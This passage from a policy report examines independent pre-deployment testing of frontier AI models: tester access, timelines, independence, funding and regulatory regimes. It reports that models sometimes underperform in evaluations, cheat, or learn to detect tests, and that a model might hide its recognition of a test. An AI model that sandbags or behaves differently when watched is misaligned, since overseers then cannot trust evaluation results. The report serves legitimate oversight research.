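Testers can also fail to get a model's best performance, which researchers call under-elicitation. A model might fail a hacking task with basic tools and pass it with better ones, so a low score may understate what the model can do.

The format of a test also affects how safe a model appears. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models in different formats, including multiple-choice questions and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. With a 20-point gap, a model that failed in 5% of cases in one format would fail in 25% in another. The size of the gap could not be predicted from a single format, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

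Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, models have sometimes performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to notice tests, so evaluators have to guess how the models would behave in ordinary use.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether models from 2025 could distinguish records of real programming work from records that UK AISI had produced with its own testing software. All of the models did about as well as guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests of whether it would sabotage safety research, with accuracy 2% to 3% higher in some settings. These negative results are only somewhat reassuring, because a model that recognised a test but did not reveal it would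 also appear to be guessing, and later models may be better at recognising tests.

#### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car regulators have dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

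The official test accurately measured the cars' emissions in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where one model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. They published their results in 2014, and American regulators publicly accused the company in September 2015, after the cars had been on sale for about six years.

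Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, whereas a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, regulators need tests the maker hasn't seen and measurements from real use to check the results against.

The US government has begun to acquire unseen tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale's head of policy says that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning that they do well on the test without having the general skill. Scale sells evaluations and so benefits from this argument, but the Volkswagen case supports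 it. Scale has already run about 30 frontier models on the questions, and a developer that records what testers send to its servers could see them.

### Enough time

The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate minimum for most outside evaluations. Developers have usually given testers less. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and testers have published, including these:

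| Model | Outside tester | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
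| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model compiled the list and its publisher made only spot checks, so some figures may be wrong. The list also leaves out models whose testing period nobody published. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 came close to four weeks. METR also reported three weeks of work on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But in July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting days rather than the weeks they once had.

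The last six models in the table came out after the EU's duty to test began, and their developers had signed the code. So the code doesn't seem to have lengthened these testers' access by much. The table is weaker evidence that the companies broke their promises, because other evaluators may have had longer access. The Commission also could not fine anyone until August 2026.

Charnock and colleagues report that testers given three weeks or less can usually find obvious flaws but lack time to design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model as planned on 5 February. A rule requiring only an attempt at outside testing would not have changed this outcome.

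A drawback of longer access is that the developer may keep changing the model while the testers work. After four weeks, the testers may have a thorough report on a version that nobody will use.

### Access to the model and its reasoning

To test what a model can do, evaluators need a version with its safeguards off. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps, because it can show whether a wrong answer came from inability, a disguised refusal or deliberate underperformance.

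UK AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models in its sabotage tests, but not that of GPT-5, so it could examine Anthropic's models more closely. If testers find suspicious reasoning more often in the models whose reasoning they can read, the more open company might look worse.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. *Black-box* access lets testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the safeguards off. *Grey-box* access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings and train it further on their own data, which can bring out hidden abilities. *White-box* access lets them see all of the internal workings. The EU code specifies only "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in capability, and white-box access for cases such as a release that depends on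 the result. By that standard, a binding test would always call for white-box access, because every release would depend on the result.

Testers also need information they can't get from the model, such as how the developer trained it and what the developer's own tests found. Developers don't always share this information in detail. For one METR evaluation, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. That confirmation is useful, but METR could not check it as it could have checked the results.

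Developers have good reasons for caution, since someone with deep access might leak a weakness in the safeguards or work out trade secrets about the model's design. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, records of what testers do and, if necessary, having testers work on the company's premises. These precautions take staff time, but banks and drug makers already manage similar inspections.

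A developer and a tester may still disagree about what a fair test requires. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a neutral authority settle such disputes. It also proposes letting testers report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't get a clean report by withholding records. It cites a case from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for its data and could not give the state's auditor complete and timely records. A testing law would need to specify how a finding of too little evidence affects a model's release, because a developer that could release the model anyway might prefer that finding to a bad one.

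### Who chooses and pays the tester

Most outside testers work only with the developer's permission. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios, and he attributes short deadlines and limited access to that dependence. Researchers who test models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out.

Paying the tester creates a further conflict of interest. An evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer has reason to avoid a finding that would end the contract. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and developers' staff often know one another and think about AI risks in similar ways, so they may overlook the same dangers even when no money is involved.

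In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. That should solve some of the access problems, but Kalkar and colleagues report tensions already over what the evaluators may publish. GovAI recommends settling access rights beforehand, so that a company can't reduce them after an evaluator finds something worrying. It also warns against giving a developer too much control over the evaluator's notes.

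*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, a waiting period before someone moves between an auditor and a developer, and disclosure of auditors' financial ties. Disclosure alone would leave auditors with an incentive to favour developers, so Kalkar and colleagues propose that a common fund pay the evaluators and that an administrator choose who reviews a disputed finding. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from such a fund, but that doesn't weaken the case for separating the payment from the choice of tester.

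State laws have begun to address independence. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors who are financially independent of the developers, but its law doesn't name an authority to decide who qualifies. California passed SB 813 in September 2026 to designate qualified verification organisations, but the law doesn't require any developer to hire one. The companies that signed the White House accord will each choose their own external auditor. They agreed in December to hire one by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

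#### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is a cautionary example of relying on the manufacturer's staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the agency could not easily hire enough experts to replace them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but many of the FAA engineers reviewing the system did not know about the change. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, while official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. A congressional committee found in 2020 that four Boeing employees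 authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result and did not report it to the agency.

Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

*Certified Safe* bases its licensing proposal on the FAA's process and cites two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the 737 MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The American record is still very good, so the crashes aren't an argument against all delegation to companies. But a regulator needs to see test results without depending on the company's employees to decide which ones matter, and SB 53 relies on developers to make that decision.

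### Staff and computing

CAISI has a small budget for a body that might one day decide whether a model can be released. It receives $10 million a year according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, though Sexton puts the figure at $15 million. Its British counterpart receives about eight times as much, or roughly £66 million a year according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

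Good tests are becoming expensive. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a developer had asked it to build a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

share of CAISI's annual budget = $1–2 million / $10 million = 10–20%

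Part of that money would buy little lasting value, because a responsible tester would report the flaws and the software makers would repair them. Longer tests also need more computing power. Some testers told Axios that they share a single connection to the model with other teams and soon reach its usage limit. Extra days would help these teams less, because they would spend some of that time waiting for access.

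A public tester like CAISI doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it can depend on politicians, and more money can't fix that. ABC News reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to two unnamed former officials cited in the report, the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more funding, while critics worry that officials might soften findings to please him or the industry.

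### Someone who has to act

A test result is more likely to change a release if someone decided in advance how to respond to it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends making specific people accountable for acting on test results. Otherwise, staff may be arguing about who should decide as the company prepares to launch.

The US government's handling of Fable 5 had the opposite weakness. Officials could withdraw the model, but nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify doing so. The government's voluntary review has a similar gap. According to CBS News, Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". But the public doesn't know what standard officials applied or what would have happened if they had found the model too dangerous.

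Three bills before Congress would give the government power to block a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- *The MONITOR Act* from Senator Adam Schiff would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- *The revised FRONTIER Act* would also use independent organisations but would not set binding federal safety standards.
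- *The SAFE AI Act*, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

The SAFE draft comes closest to combining a test with a standard and an authority. It would also cover the private use that METR worries about. But most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, and developers might have replaced today's models several times by then. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, before most of the testing meant to guide those orders was in place.

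### A deadline and a default

Any rule that makes a launch wait for a decision also needs to set a time limit for that decision. American drug regulation shows the risks of both hurried and slow reviews.

In September 1960, a company applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The agency then had only 60 days to object to a new drug. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By late November 1961, more than 14 months after the application, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

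Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would let the NSA extend its review only once. An official in Kelsey's position would have 60 days, unless the agency could block the launch by recommending further tests. The Commerce Department should therefore say when an application is complete, so that a developer can't use up the review period by sending its records late.

Congress ended approval by default in 1962, and by the late 1980s a new drug typically took more than two years to get through review. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, cutting its review from 30 months to 12 would save 1,500 more lives in total.

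cost of the longer review = 1,000 lives per year × 18/12 years = 1,500 lives

In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet targets for review times. Those times fell to about a year by the end of the 1990s. The agency now aims to decide most applications for new drugs within ten months, or six for a priority drug, after an initial 60-day check.

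The targets may have encouraged some hurried decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The study included few withdrawals, and agency staff disputed the analysis. The finding is still a reason to give reviewers more resources along with a deadline, as Congress did, and to allow an extension when a result is worrying.

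A ten-month review would be far too slow for AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a review of the first model would have ended after two replacements were out. The NSA's 30 days contain about 21 business days, just over the EU code's minimum. That seems a reasonable starting point for a hosted model, which officials can still stop later. Approval by default is much riskier for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it if testers find a problem after release. A law could let hosted models launch if the deadline passes without a decision, but require a decision before anyone publishes a model's parameters.

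### Testing again, and testing safely

A test result applies to the version the testers examined. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version and use, and require a new review after an update. They would also have testers check that fixing one fault has not caused another. The 737 MAX shows why reviewers need to know about changes made during a review.

Repeating every test after every update would be wasteful. A small correction to a filter might need only a day of automated tests, while new tools that let a model act on a network could justify a full evaluation. Regulators writing the rules for Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would have to decide how much testing each kind of update requires. A rule based on a model's new capabilities would be harder to avoid than one based on its name or version number.

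Tests after release have to include evidence from real use. Bengio and colleagues describe models that made more errors in practice than others with similar benchmark scores. Developers can look for such differences in customers' complaints and records of blocked requests. Outsiders need access to some of those records too, for the same reason that regulators needed to measure Volkswagen's cars on the road.

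More testing also means more chances for a test to cause harm, as the break-ins of July 2026 showed. Some of those tests ran at an outside company, so a law that requires independent evaluators should also require them to have secure facilities. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check the security of an organisation's facilities before it qualifies as an evaluator. GovAI suggests automatic alerts and agreed procedures for responding to them.

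Not every developer seems to have taken the problem seriously. When EquiStamp's head brought up the cost of buying unpublished flaws, one frontier company suggested that its model could look for new ones on the open internet. That would have saved money by running the test on other people's systems. Stricter rules would exclude some small testing organisations, but an organisation that can't isolate a model from the internet shouldn't be testing how well the model attacks computers when its safeguards are off.

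### Open-weight and foreign models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so testers also need to train it further before release. Charnock and colleagues consider the access needed for this especially valuable for models that users can modify. If testers measure only how often the original version refuses harmful requests, they learn little about what people will be able to do with the model once they retrain it.

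After release, independent testers can study the model for months with complete access to its internal workings, and they don't need the developer's permission. They can warn defenders about the capabilities attackers now have and help officials judge whether holding back a similar American model would protect anyone. But their findings come too late for the developer to withhold the model they tested.

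A country can legally require tests of foreign models that companies offer in its market, but it has little power over model files that people download from elsewhere. Another of Gottheimer's bills, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from US government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The ban might protect those devices from hidden faults in the models, but it would not stop a criminal from using one.

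### How the regimes compare

The ratings in the table reflect each regime's rules and how testers have worked under them. The EU column applies to companies that signed the code. The US column covers the voluntary federal arrangements, and its mark for the power to act is based on export controls. China's column covers its test of the content models produce, because its published standard does not measure dangerous capabilities. The main duties in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

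California scores low mainly because SB 53 does not require outside testing. The deadline row is unmet where no official reviews a model before launch, because the result may come after release. China's algorithm registration rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete application, but a company can't assume approval if they miss that deadline. "Unclear" means there is too little public evidence to judge.

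| Condition | European Union | China | California | US federal | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time for outside testers | Partly met | Unclear | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet |
| Access without safeguards, and to reasoning | Partly met | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met |
| Testers not chosen or paid by the developer | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met | Met |
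| Staff and computing | Partly met | Unclear | Unmet | Partly met | Met |
| Thresholds tied to a response | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Unmet | Unmet |
| Someone able to stop a release | Met | Met | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet |
| A deadline, and a default if officials miss it | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet |
| New tests after changes and after release | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
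| Secure test environments | Partly met | Unclear | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met |
| Coverage of open-weight and foreign models | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
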